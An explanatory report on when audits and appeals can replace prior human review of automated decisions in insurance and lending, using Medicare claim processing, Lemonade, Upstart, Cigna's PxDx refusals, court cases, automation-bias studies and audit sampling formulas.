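# Audits and appeals in place of prior human review in automated finance and insurance

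## Checks before and after an automated decision

Banks, insurers and public insurance programs use software to decide whether to grant a loan, pay a claim or cover a treatment. In *prior review*, a person examines the software's decision before it takes effect. Without prior review, any check comes after the decision takes effect. This check may be an *audit*, which the institution or an outside body starts, or an *appeal*, in which the affected person or their representative asks for the decision to be reconsidered.

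The software can make two kinds of error. In a *wrong approval*, the institution grants a payment, loan or claim that the rules do not allow, and in a *wrong refusal*, it turns down one that they do allow. Whether audits and appeals can replace prior review depends largely on which of these errors they find, and on whether anyone can still undo the harm by then.

Much of the evidence comes from health insurance in the United States, above all from Medicare, the federal program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare spent $1.1 trillion in fiscal 2024, according to *Medicare payment operations and improving payment accuracy* (Feinberg, Ray and Johnson, 2025). In traditional, fee-for-service Medicare, the government pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers for each service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, hires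 private companies called Medicare administrative contractors, or payment contractors for short, to handle these claims. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member, adjusted for the expected cost of that member's care, and the insurers pay the doctors and hospitals.

### The path of a claim

Suppose a clinic gives a patient a full 12-lead electrocardiogram and bills fee-for-service Medicare separately for the test and for a heart rhythm strip. Medicare handles these charges through a fixed process, which MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes in detail in its chapter *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026).

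The claim reaches the payment contractor electronically and runs through programmed checks called edits. The first set confirms that the claim is complete and that the basic facts about patient, clinic and dates are correct. The second set compares the claim with others that the contractor has paid or has pending, and checks for an authorization number if the service needs one. The third set applies Medicare's payment and coverage rules. It includes more than 4.5 million edits for services that providers should not bill together and for quantities that make no sense, such as the trimming of 13 toenails. One of these edits screens out the rhythm strip because it is already part of the full electrocardiogram.

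Feinberg and colleagues class all three levels as automated. The programmed edits can reject an exact duplicate without an employee. When a claim resembles an earlier one without matching it exactly, the software passes it to more complex edits, an employee, or both. This closer check may find a code for "left" or "right" showing that the patient had the same procedure on both sides of the body. Employees also judge, case by case, whether a treatment was medically necessary, and they can ask the clinic for records, but MedPAC notes that employees review only a small number of claims this way.

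After paying the claim, the contractor may select it for an audit. If Medicare should not have covered the service, or the clinic billed it incorrectly, the contractor must try to get the money back. This is usually called "pay and chase". CMS also hires other firms to audit paid claims, and pays some of them a share of what they recover. The clinic or the patient can appeal the refused part of the claim through as many as five levels, and the payment contractor handles the first. The person who handles the clinic's appeal may well be the first to look at the refused rhythm strip.

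### The path of a loan

A loan application has fewer steps. Upstart, a US company that supplies models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, is a convenient example because it publishes figures on automation. An applicant asks for a rate, the software assesses the risk, and the applicant may receive an offer. If the applicant accepts, the lender confirms the details and pays out the loan.

A person could step in before the offer, or between acceptance and payout, for instance to read a pay slip. Upstart (2026) reports in its second-quarter results that for car loans and home equity credit lines, a person must sometimes act before funding because of local requirements or outside parties. For personal loans, the whole process can run without human involvement.

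After payout, the lender can check a sample of loan files to see whether each borrower met its rules. Unlike insurers, lenders also get a rough sign of wrong approvals when borrowers stop paying. But a borrower who met every rule can still lose a job and default, and one who lied about income may repay in full. A refused applicant in the United States has nothing like Medicare's five levels of appeal, but can ask the lender to reconsider or go to another lender.

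### Who bears the loss, and who finds the error

The institution pays first for a wrong approval. For Medicare, that means taxpayers and the people who pay premiums; for a private insurer, its owners and in time its other customers; for a loan, the lender or an investor who has bought the debt. The recipient can also be harmed, since a clinic may have to return money it has already spent and a borrower may be left with a debt too large to repay.

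A wrong refusal harms the applicant, while the institution keeps the money unless someone complains. If an insurer refuses before treatment, the patient waits, pays privately or goes without. If it refuses afterwards, the clinic goes unpaid or the patient gets the bill. A refused borrower may find credit only at a higher price.

Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of a US company that sells home, car and pet insurance, warns investors that its algorithms might write policies the company should not write, price them badly or overpay claims. All of these errors would cost the company money. The summary of risks also lists the denial of claims as a danger to the business, but separately and without mentioning the algorithms.

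The two later checks divide in the same way. An audit that samples payments can find wrong approvals and wrong amounts, but not wrong refusals, because a refused claim produces no payment to sample. Appeals come almost entirely from people who were refused, because someone who received money in error has no reason to appeal. There are exceptions. A borrower may complain that an approved loan costs too much, and a hospital may appeal when an auditor demands money back, though in that case an audit has already found the payment.

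An audit of payments misses the claims that were refused. According to MedPAC, Medicare's payment contractors initially refused 8 percent of claims from hospitals and other facilities (Part A), 10 percent of claims for physician and outpatient services (Part B) and 14 percent of claims for medical equipment in 2024. These rates don't show how many refusals were wrong. Applied to 2023 claim volumes, they imply roughly 100 million refusals a year, and unless someone deliberately samples them, a refusal is reviewed only if the clinic or the patient asks. An institution can audit its own refusals, but it has less reason to do so than to audit its payments, because every error it finds among the refusals costs it money.

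### Three terms that sound alike

*Prior authorization*, *prepayment review* and *prior review* all describe something that happens early, and readers of insurance documents often take one for another.

| Term | When | What it settles | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Before treatment | Whether the insurer will pay for the treatment | Software, a person, or both |
| Prepayment review | After treatment, before the money leaves | Whether this claim meets the rules | Often a person reading medical records; software can do part of it |
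| Prior review | Before an automated decision takes effect | Whether the software decided correctly | Always a person |

Medicare's rules for ambulances allow the same trips to be checked at either of two stages. A company that regularly drives patients to dialysis can ask for prior authorization. If it doesn't, the payment contractor examines its claims before paying them.

The terms "prior authorization" and "prepayment review" do not indicate whether a person took part. In January 2026, CMS began testing prior authorization for selected services in six states under its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Companies that specialize in artificial intelligence carry out the reviews. Providers in those states can request authorization in advance, or deliver the service and accept a review before payment. If an insurer's software grants an authorization without anyone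 looking at it, the service has received prior authorization but no prior human review.

Medicare documents also use a fourth term, *preclaim review*. The provider may begin treatment before requesting the review, but receives the decision before submitting the claim. Payment contractors use this review for some home health agencies and rehabilitation hospitals.

### Why so many checks come at the end

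The most obvious reason is volume. The payment contractors handled more than 1.1 billion fee-for-service claims in fiscal 2023 and paid out about $431.5 billion, according to CMS figures cited by MedPAC. That is roughly three million claims a day, averaging about $390 each. Spending ten minutes on every claim would take more than 90,000 people working full time, mostly on claims with nothing wrong in them.

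By law, a payment contractor must pay a "clean" claim within 30 days of receiving it or owe the provider interest. A claim is clean only if it complies with every Medicare policy and needs no further investigation, so a contractor can hold back one that looks suspicious. The deadline is therefore a much greater obstacle to reviewing every claim before payment than to reviewing selected ones.

Human review also adds staff costs. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* puts the cost of handling one pet insurance claim at $44 in 2021 and $14 in 2025, a fall that the company credits largely to AI. These figures cover all claim handling, not only the checking of decisions, but they suggest that on a small veterinary bill, an employee's time can cost a good part of the amount claimed. Health insurers hope for similar savings. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk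 and colleagues, 2026) lists other motives for automating, including reducing errors and freeing human reviewers for complex cases.

Medicare has recently moved some checks from after payment to before it. MedPAC describes review after payment as the traditional method, and prior authorization and preclaim review as newer tools that CMS applies to a limited set of services. Since September 2024, CMS has also expanded prepayment review for newly enrolled hospices in six states because it was concerned about how fast their number was growing. Medicare still pays most claims before any review, with earlier checks where CMS expects problems.

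### How many decisions no person sees

Industry surveys are of limited help here because they mostly count companies, and an insurer that uses AI just to sort its mail could be included. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 84 percent of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* gives 70 percent for property insurers and 88 percent for car insurers, including those that only plan to use it.

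Lemonade reported in a company filing that its software had automated roughly 55 percent of claims as of 31 December 2025, meaning that these claims were processed instantly or nearly instantly from start to finish. The same software takes the customer's first report of a loss 96 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often it decides the claim. When a claim exceeds what the company lets the software settle, or raises concerns, the software assigns it to an employee. Growth in the automated share has been modest, since Willard (2023) reported in *Lemonade shatters record by using AI to settle a claim* that nearly half of claims were handled with AI.

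Willard discussed an insurance claim for a bicycle stolen in London, which Lemonade settled in two seconds. According to the company's account in Insurance Business' *Lemonade UK makes claims record*, the software reviewed the claim, ran its anti-fraud algorithms and sent payment instructions to the bank in that time. A person could therefore check the payment only afterwards, in an audit.

Rates of full automation are higher in lending. Upstart fully automated 91 percent of its loans in the second quarter of 2026, when it arranged 558,014 of them. The percentage excludes draws on its revolving credit line. In its third-quarter results, Upstart (2026) reported 574,089 loans and again put the automated share above 90 percent. "Fully automated" means that Upstart itself required no human involvement through payout for personal loans, but only through approval for car and home loans. Because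 the percentage covers only loans that were made, it cannot show how often a person looked at a refusal. Only 19.7 percent of rate inquiries became loans in the second quarter, and the rest include both people whom the software refused and people who did not like the offer. The automated share also varies a great deal by product. On its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart put the share for home loans at just over a quarter.

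Health insurers say their prior authorization software approves simple requests and sends the others to staff, and executives at UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna say AI never refuses care. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* reports that many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals based on clinical questions. A growing number of state laws require a person to sign off on such refusals. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter accepts that the executives' claim is technically true but objects that the software still chooses which requests could be refused. Sutter works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has a stake in the dispute, but the objection is valid regardless. A physician who sees only the requests the software sets aside is not seeing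 a random sample, and nobody reviews the approved requests unless the insurer audits them.

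## Choosing which decisions can take effect without prior review

An institution can keep prior review for some decisions and drop it for others. To choose, it has to compare the cost of a check with the cost of the remaining errors. It can calculate both in dollars per decision.

### The cost rule

For a group of similar decisions, such as veterinary claims under $200, let *p* be the chance that any one is wrong and *L* the loss if nobody corrects it. Without checks, errors cost an average of *pL* per decision.

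Prior review costs *c* per decision and stops a share *q* of the wrong ones. The other errors still do their damage, so the total cost per decision is

c + pL(1 − q)

Later checks, meaning audits and appeals together, cost *k* per decision, averaged over all decisions, including the many that nobody audits or appeals. They find a share *d* of the errors, but finding an error does not always repair it. A clinic may go bankrupt before an auditor asks for the money back, and a patient who wins an appeal in June has still gone without treatment since March. If *r* is the share of the loss that a correction undoes, later checks remove a share *dr* of the loss, and the total is

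k + pL(1 − dr)

Prior review is worth its cost when the first total is lower than the second, which simplifies to

c − k < pL(q − dr)

The left side is the extra cost of checking first, and the right side is the extra loss that checking first prevents. If q is no larger than dr, no loss is big enough to justify paying more for prior review.

The rule assumes that a decision gets either prior review or later checks, but people can often appeal even a reviewed decision. If the later checks happen either way and cost the same, prior review helps only by preventing damage that they would not have repaired. Prior review is then worthwhile when c is less than pLq(1 − dr), provided that later checks are as good at finding errors a reviewer would miss as errors a reviewer would catch. The two versions of the rule usually give the same answer, as they do in both of the following examples.

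### A small claim and a refused course of rehabilitation

All the numbers in this table are invented, although the 13 percent error rate borrows from a federal estimate for refusals in Medicare Advantage.

| | Small claim paid in error | Rehabilitation wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, p | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Loss if never corrected, L | $150 | $16,000 |
| Share of errors prior review stops, q | 0.8 | 0.7 |
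| Share of errors later checks find, d | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Share of the loss a correction undoes, r | 1 | 0.5 |
| Extra loss prior review prevents, pL(q − dr) | $5.25 | $1,279 |

Suppose prior review of the small claim costs $24 more than later checks. It would save only $5.25, so the insurer should pay first and audit afterwards. Even a reviewer who caught every error, in a system with no later checks, would save only $7.50 a claim. Prior review would cover its extra cost only if the claim were worth at least about $686, or if the error rate on $150 claims reached about 23 percent.

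That second threshold is useful because errors are rarely spread evenly across claims. If the insurer can identify a group of small claims with a 30 percent error rate, perhaps those from newly opened clinics, prior review saves $31.50 on each claim and pays for itself. Medicare's selective prepayment review is based on the same reasoning.

For the refused rehabilitation, prior review is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,279 more than later checks. Former insurance executives told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that an ordinary refusal on medical grounds, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. If the extra cost is $300, prior review is worthwhile as long as it stops at least about 23 percent of the errors. The $16,000 loss estimate is harder to defend because it depends on pricing a patient's lost recovery. But at an extra cost of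 $300, any loss above roughly $3,750 is enough to justify prior review.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats a dollar lost by an insurer the same as a dollar lost by a patient. By this measure, refusing one $16,000 course of rehabilitation is as bad as overpaying about 107 small claims. But an insurer can absorb those overpayments, while a family may have to borrow to cover the $16,000. An institution that wants to account for this difference can multiply L by a weight, but it has to choose the weight openly because it can't be calculated.

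The calculation also leaves out delay. Prior review holds up every case it covers, and in the small-claim example 95 of every 100 claimants would wait for a check they did not need. If waiting costs each claimant $3, c should include that $3. Restricting prior review to refusals avoids most of this cost, since people the software approves do not wait.

The hardest omission to repair is that the institution choosing the check often does not bear L. An insurer keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so reviewing refusals before they take effect means paying both the reviewer and the claims the reviewer approves. If the insurer considers only its own finances, it will review too few refusals. Executives of nearly every major US health insurer have told Wall Street analysts that using AI for coverage decisions would save money, according to KFF Health News. Those savings can come from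 cheaper administration or from paying out less, and only the first is a gain under the rule.

### Mathews and Goldberg

The US Supreme Court weighed much the same factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file and letting him reply in writing, but before he could appear at a full hearing. The Court rejected his argument that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing first.

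The Court set out three considerations for such cases. The first is the private interest at stake, which corresponds to L in the rule. The second is the risk of error under the existing procedure (p), together with the probable value of further safeguards (the gap between q and dr). The third is the government's interest, including the expense of the extra procedure (c − k). The Court assigned no numbers to any of them.

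Its reasons fit the rule well, though. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the justices thought that a recipient who lost them would probably have something else to live on. Most of the evidence consisted of written medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. A recipient who won later would receive back pay, which makes r high, even though the justices acknowledged that a final decision could take more than a year. They also had trouble estimating p, since the reversal rates before them ranged from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent, depending on whether one counted all decisions or only appealed ones.

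Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required New York City to hold a hearing before ending welfare payments. People on welfare may have nothing else to live on, and back pay months later does not undo the hunger or eviction in between. The two cases therefore differ mainly in r.

*Goldberg* also depended on an assumption about q. According to *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, the Court presumed that agencies would decide more accurately if they gave people rights like those in a courtroom. Ames and colleagues argue that agencies deciding very large numbers of cases have still struggled to reach adequate accuracy.

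Both rulings interpret the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not private insurers. Private insurers are governed by their contracts, statutes and regulators. In *Mathews*, the Court also did not approve decisions that no person had examined, since officials had read Eldridge's file before they stopped his benefits. The dispute was over how much human review had to come before that.

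### How many errors reviewers stop

Evidence from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County suggests that reviewers can stop far fewer errors than the 80 and 70 percent assumed in the two examples. Debt buyers, which purchase unpaid debts and try to collect them, ask the court for a default judgment when the borrower does not answer a lawsuit. Court staff spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages.

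In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained research assistants reviewed such files again. In a random sample of 92 requests, they found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. The court had rejected none of the six, so the measured q was zero, although six cases are too few for a precise estimate and the requests were made by people rather than software.

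The same team then gave similar files to 66 law students, with an 80-minute training session, an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes a case. Students working alone stopped 73 percent of the most serious defects, while those with an AI assistant that cited passages from the file stopped 82 percent. With only 11 such defects, that difference is a single case. The students outperformed the court by a much wider margin despite having less experience, and the extra time and checklist probably explain a good part of that difference.

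Students working alone also rejected 18 percent of the requests that had no serious defect, and students with the assistant rejected 9 percent. The cost rule has no term for such false alarms, and it needs one whenever errors are rare. If five of 100 small claims are wrong, a reviewer with a q of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 9 percent stops four of the wrong claims, but also eight or nine of the 95 good ones. The cost of sorting out those good claims belongs in c.

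People who check software can also rely too heavily on its output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called *automation bias*. Students with the assistant, for example, corrected most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people both overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its bad advice, and how much they do so depends on the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is.

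Better software can make reviewers less attentive. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua explains this with a formal model in which a reviewer gains less from staying attentive as the software improves.

In the cost rule, q can therefore fall as p falls. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate in the rehabilitation example to 6.5 percent, and reviewers relax until they stop 40 percent of errors instead of 70. The value of prior review drops from $1,279 a case to about $328. An institution that measured q only once, with its old software, would keep paying for reviews worth about a quarter of what it believed.

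### When reviewers do better

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker or absent among experts doing something close to their real jobs. Similarly, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found that showing readers a more favorable algorithmic score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

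But a reviewer who often rejects the software's advice does not necessarily catch its errors. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, describes an experiment in which banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice in only 55 percent of cases, but they followed discriminatory advice as readily as advice from a system built to be fair. To raise q, a reviewer has to disagree in the right cases, and these professionals did not. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result for 528 Americans who screened job applicants and largely adopted the racial preferences of the simulated AI.

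Instructing people to question an AI's recommendations appears to help. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when researchers encouraged them to do so.

Information the software lacks also helps. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, used software alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and has used both since. The software recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A randomly assigned officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision.

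Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the software. Loan officers added profit on average, and added more when they recorded information not easily available to the software, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why a lawsuit had arisen. They added less at peak hours and around holidays, when they came from the borrower's hometown, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. Each of these effects was modest, at most about 1.4 percent of the amount lent. Because the comparison covers only approved loans, it cannot show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

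An earlier randomized experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta covered 428 lenders that use a machine-generated credit model when they extend trade credit. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, lenders with more freedom to depart from the model reduced their credit risk more. These results favor prior review, but half an hour of conversation costs far more than a glance at a screen, so a lender can afford it only where L is large.

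### A randomized test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether checking drafts improves decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges rather than software rule on disputed veterans' benefits, mostly disability compensation. In the years studied, some 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year. The Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions for an extra review by experienced staff attorneys. When an attorney found a legal error, the judge received a memo and could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

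Random selection made this a natural experiment, so any later difference between the reviewed cases and the rest should come from the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) followed nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to a court or how often cases came back to the Board to be decided again. With that many cases, a useful effect would have been hard to miss.

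The failure came from how the Board used the reviews, not from a lack of skill. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) describes the reviewers as an elite group. The Board turned their results into an "accuracy rate", which it reported to Congress as between 91 and 95 percent. Every error the attorneys recorded would have lowered that rate, so the Board counted errors very sparingly. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the cases still came back nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans presumably appeal the weaker decisions more often, so this is not the error rate for all decisions, but it is still hard to reconcile with 91 percent accuracy.

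One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office and come to suspect that its work was not helping veterans. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Board still checks a random sample of drafts each month but has not fully assessed why common errors occur. The lesson for anyone designing prior review is to keep the reviewers' findings separate from the figures used to judge their institution.

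### Cigna's PxDx refusals

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, uses a system called PxDx to check whether it covers the billed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. According to ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, company doctors then signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Internal records showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

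If this account is correct, the doctors' q was close to zero. Even an able doctor cannot find an error in the list without seeing medical records and while spending only a second on each case.

The same documents show why an insurer might want such a system. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review would have cost a few hundred dollars, so the refusals were profitable only if the review was much cheaper. Cigna also expected just 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. One person who did appeal was a Maryland doctor whose claim for a $350 blood test had been refused. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

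Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap services and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It also said that the process runs only after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim.

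The argument about AI matters little for the cost rule, because software sorts the claims either way. The point about timing matters more, because L is a bill rather than a missed recovery when the patient has already had the treatment. For a $350 bill, with the error rate and q from the rehabilitation example and full repair for the 5 percent who appeal, prior review would prevent only about $30 of loss per refusal. A full medical review would cost many times that.

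When reviewing these claims costs more than it saves, the insurer still has to choose which errors to accept. The cost of review does not by itself justify letting software refuse claims unchecked, because the insurer can instead pay them without review, as Cigna did for the nerve test until 2014. The insurer can audit payments later, whereas most patients will not appeal a refusal.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's interpretation of its insurance plan as letting an algorithm decide medical necessity "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx to refuse the claims of three of the plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he granted a motion to dismiss in part. At that stage,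 he was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong.

On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the schedule both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna's opposition is due on January 11, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on March 15. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

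Reviewers who take their time can be just as ineffective if they aren't allowed to depart from the software's output. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose algorithm predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. The company's 2023 target was reportedly to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and staff who missed it reportedly risked discipline. The UK standard set out in Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

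### Measuring q

An institution can measure q for its own reviewers by adapting the Los Angeles method. It draws a random sample from all the software's decisions, whether or not reviewers later stopped them. Trained people decide each case afresh from the file and a checklist, without seeing what the software or the reviewer concluded. Worledge and colleagues used three independent readings per case, at about 14 minutes each, and took the majority view. The share of wrong decisions that the reviewers stopped is q, and the share of correct decisions that they stopped is the false alarm rate.

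The result can reverse the choice. If q is zero, as it was in Los Angeles, the right side of the rule for the refused rehabilitation falls from $1,279 to minus $177. The insurer would then do better with appeals and audits alone, even if prior review cost no more than they do. This would remain true until the insurer gave its reviewers the time, records and authority to find mistakes.

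## Measuring wrong approvals with random audits

The cost rule needs a value for *p*, the chance that a decision is wrong. People rarely appeal wrong approvals, so an institution without prior review can estimate *p* for its approvals only by thoroughly examining a random sample of them.

Such an audit measures errors but removes very few of them. Medicare's annual audit covers fewer than 40,000 claims out of more than a billion, or about one in 30,000, so on its own it adds almost nothing to *d*, the share of errors that later checks find. CMS runs it to learn how often payments are wrong and which kinds of claim to check more closely.

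### Deciding what counts as an error

Auditors need a written definition of an error before they start reviewing files. The definition must specify whether a payment is wrong when the treatment was justified but a signature is missing, whether underpayments count, and whether a clinic's $120 bill for a $100 service counts as one wrong claim or as $20 of wrong payment.

These choices change the result noticeably, as CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) shows. Until 2003, Medicare's official rate was overpayments minus underpayments. Since 2004 it has been their sum. For 2025 the sum is about 6.6 percent of spending, while subtraction would give about 6.1 percent. When hospitals admit patients for procedures they should have billed as outpatient care, CMS also deducts what they could have billed Medicare for the outpatient version. It estimates this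 amount by repricing a random subsample of these claims. The deduction lowers the 2025 rate from 6.75 to 6.55 percent, a difference of $879 million.

How strictly reviewers apply the rules affects the measured rate even more. The rate rose from 3.6 percent in 2008 to 12.4 percent in 2009, almost entirely because reviewers recorded far more cases of insufficient documentation and unnecessary treatment. CMS had told them to enforce the documentation rules more strictly, so the increase does not mean that errors by doctors and hospitals had tripled in a year.

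### Drawing the sample and weighting it

In a random sample, every payment has a known chance of selection. These chances can differ between payments, and they should differ when a few payments account for most of the money.

If an insurer paid 9,900 claims of $100 and 100 claims of $50,000, the large claims would account for 83 percent of the money, but a simple random sample of 500 would include only about five of them. The insurer would do better to divide the claims into two groups, called *strata*, and examine all 100 large claims and a random 400 of the small ones. Each small claim in the sample would then represent 9,900 ÷ 400, or 24.75, small claims.

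Suppose the auditors find 20 small claims and three large ones that the insurer should not have paid at all. The estimated loss is 20 × 24.75 × $100 for the small claims plus 3 × $50,000 for the large ones, or $199,500. That is 3.3 percent of the money, although about 5 percent of the claims are wrong. Medicare's audit uses the same kind of weighting. If a stratum *k* holds *N* claims and the auditors examine *n* of them, the estimate of the money paid in error is

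Σₖ (Nₖ ÷ nₖ) × (errors found in stratum k, in dollars)

An institution can also divide cases into strata by risk and sample some more heavily, such as claims from new clinics. It must then weight the results to account for the uneven sampling, or the extra risky cases will inflate the overall error rate. A review of only suspect cases cannot produce an overall rate. In Medicare's Targeted Probe and Educate program, for example, payment contractors examine 20 to 40 claims from a selected provider in each of up to three rounds and then explain the mistakes. This is a sensible way to correct a provider's billing, but the results can't be used to estimate the error rate among providers in general.

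When auditors cannot obtain a file, they should keep the case in the sample and report it separately as missing. Replacing it with one that is easier to obtain can bias the sample, because clinics that cannot produce their records may differ from the rest.

The reviewers should work blind to all earlier decisions, as they do when an institution measures *q*. If the sample contained only payments, reviewers could infer that every case had been approved, so mixing in some refused cases makes it harder for them to assume that the answer is "approve". Having a second person independently review part of the sample also shows how often competent reviewers disagree.

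### How many cases to examine

For a simple random sample in which every case counts equally, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / e²

Here *n* is the number of cases, *p* the expected error rate and *e* the margin of error. The number 1.96 corresponds to a confidence level of 95 percent, which means that if the institution repeated the audit many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

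With an expected error rate of 7 percent and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 0.0004, or about 625 cases. A margin of half a percentage point requires about 10,000, because each halving of the margin quadruples the number of cases needed.

The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula. A sample of 625 is about as informative for a lender with 100,000 loans as for an insurer with 100 million claims, so random audits cost large institutions less per decision. If the audit covers a large share of the cases, a correction reduces the sample size needed.

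Auditors should always report the error rate with its confidence interval. An auditor who finds 44 errors in 625 cases should report 7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 9 percent. Without the interval, readers may treat a rate of 6 percent the following year as progress, although chance could easily explain the difference.

Rates measured in money need larger samples than the simple formula gives, because one expensive mistake can noticeably change the total. Medicare's 2025 estimate is based on 37,651 claims. The simple formula would give a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points, but the published interval runs from 5.9 to 7.2 percent, a margin more than twice as wide.

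Estimates for small groups can be almost useless. From 76 Wyoming claims, CMS estimated an error rate of 18.5 percent, with an interval from minus 7 to plus 44 percent, even though an error rate can't be negative. The usual method for calculating intervals is unreliable when there are few cases or few errors, so auditors should then use an exact method or combine several years of data.

### Errors that samples miss

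If a defect affects one payment in 10,000, a random audit of 1,000 payments has about a 9.5 percent chance of including an affected payment, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5 percent. In a program the size of fee-for-service Medicare, the same defect would produce about 110,000 wrong payments a year.

An audit that finds no errors still puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. According to the *rule of three*, if n random cases contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n.

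If auditors find no errors in 1,000 cases, the error rate is probably below 0.3 percent. To show that it is probably below one in 10,000, they would need to check 30,000 cases without finding an error. That would take 7,000 hours at 14 minutes a case, the time a single reading took in the Los Angeles study of court files.

Random audits are useful for estimating errors that are common enough to appear in them, so an institution worried about a rare but costly error needs other methods as well. It can search all its payments for a known pattern, such as two payments for the same operation, or run invented cases with known answers through the software before and after each update.

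### When the auditors are wrong

The sampling formula assumes that auditors judge every case correctly. Let *s* be the share of real errors they catch and *f* the share of correct payments they wrongly fault. The rate they report will then be, on average,

reported rate = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose 2 percent of payments are wrong, and the auditors catch 90 percent of the errors but fault 5 percent of the correct payments. Of 1,000 payments, 20 are wrong and 980 are right. The auditors catch 18 of the 20 and fault 49 of the 980, so they report 67 errors, or 6.7 percent. This is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the payments they report as errors were correct.

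A larger sample doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The institution has to measure s and f instead, by having a more careful panel repeat some of the reviews, including ones where the auditors found nothing wrong. It can then rearrange the formula:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

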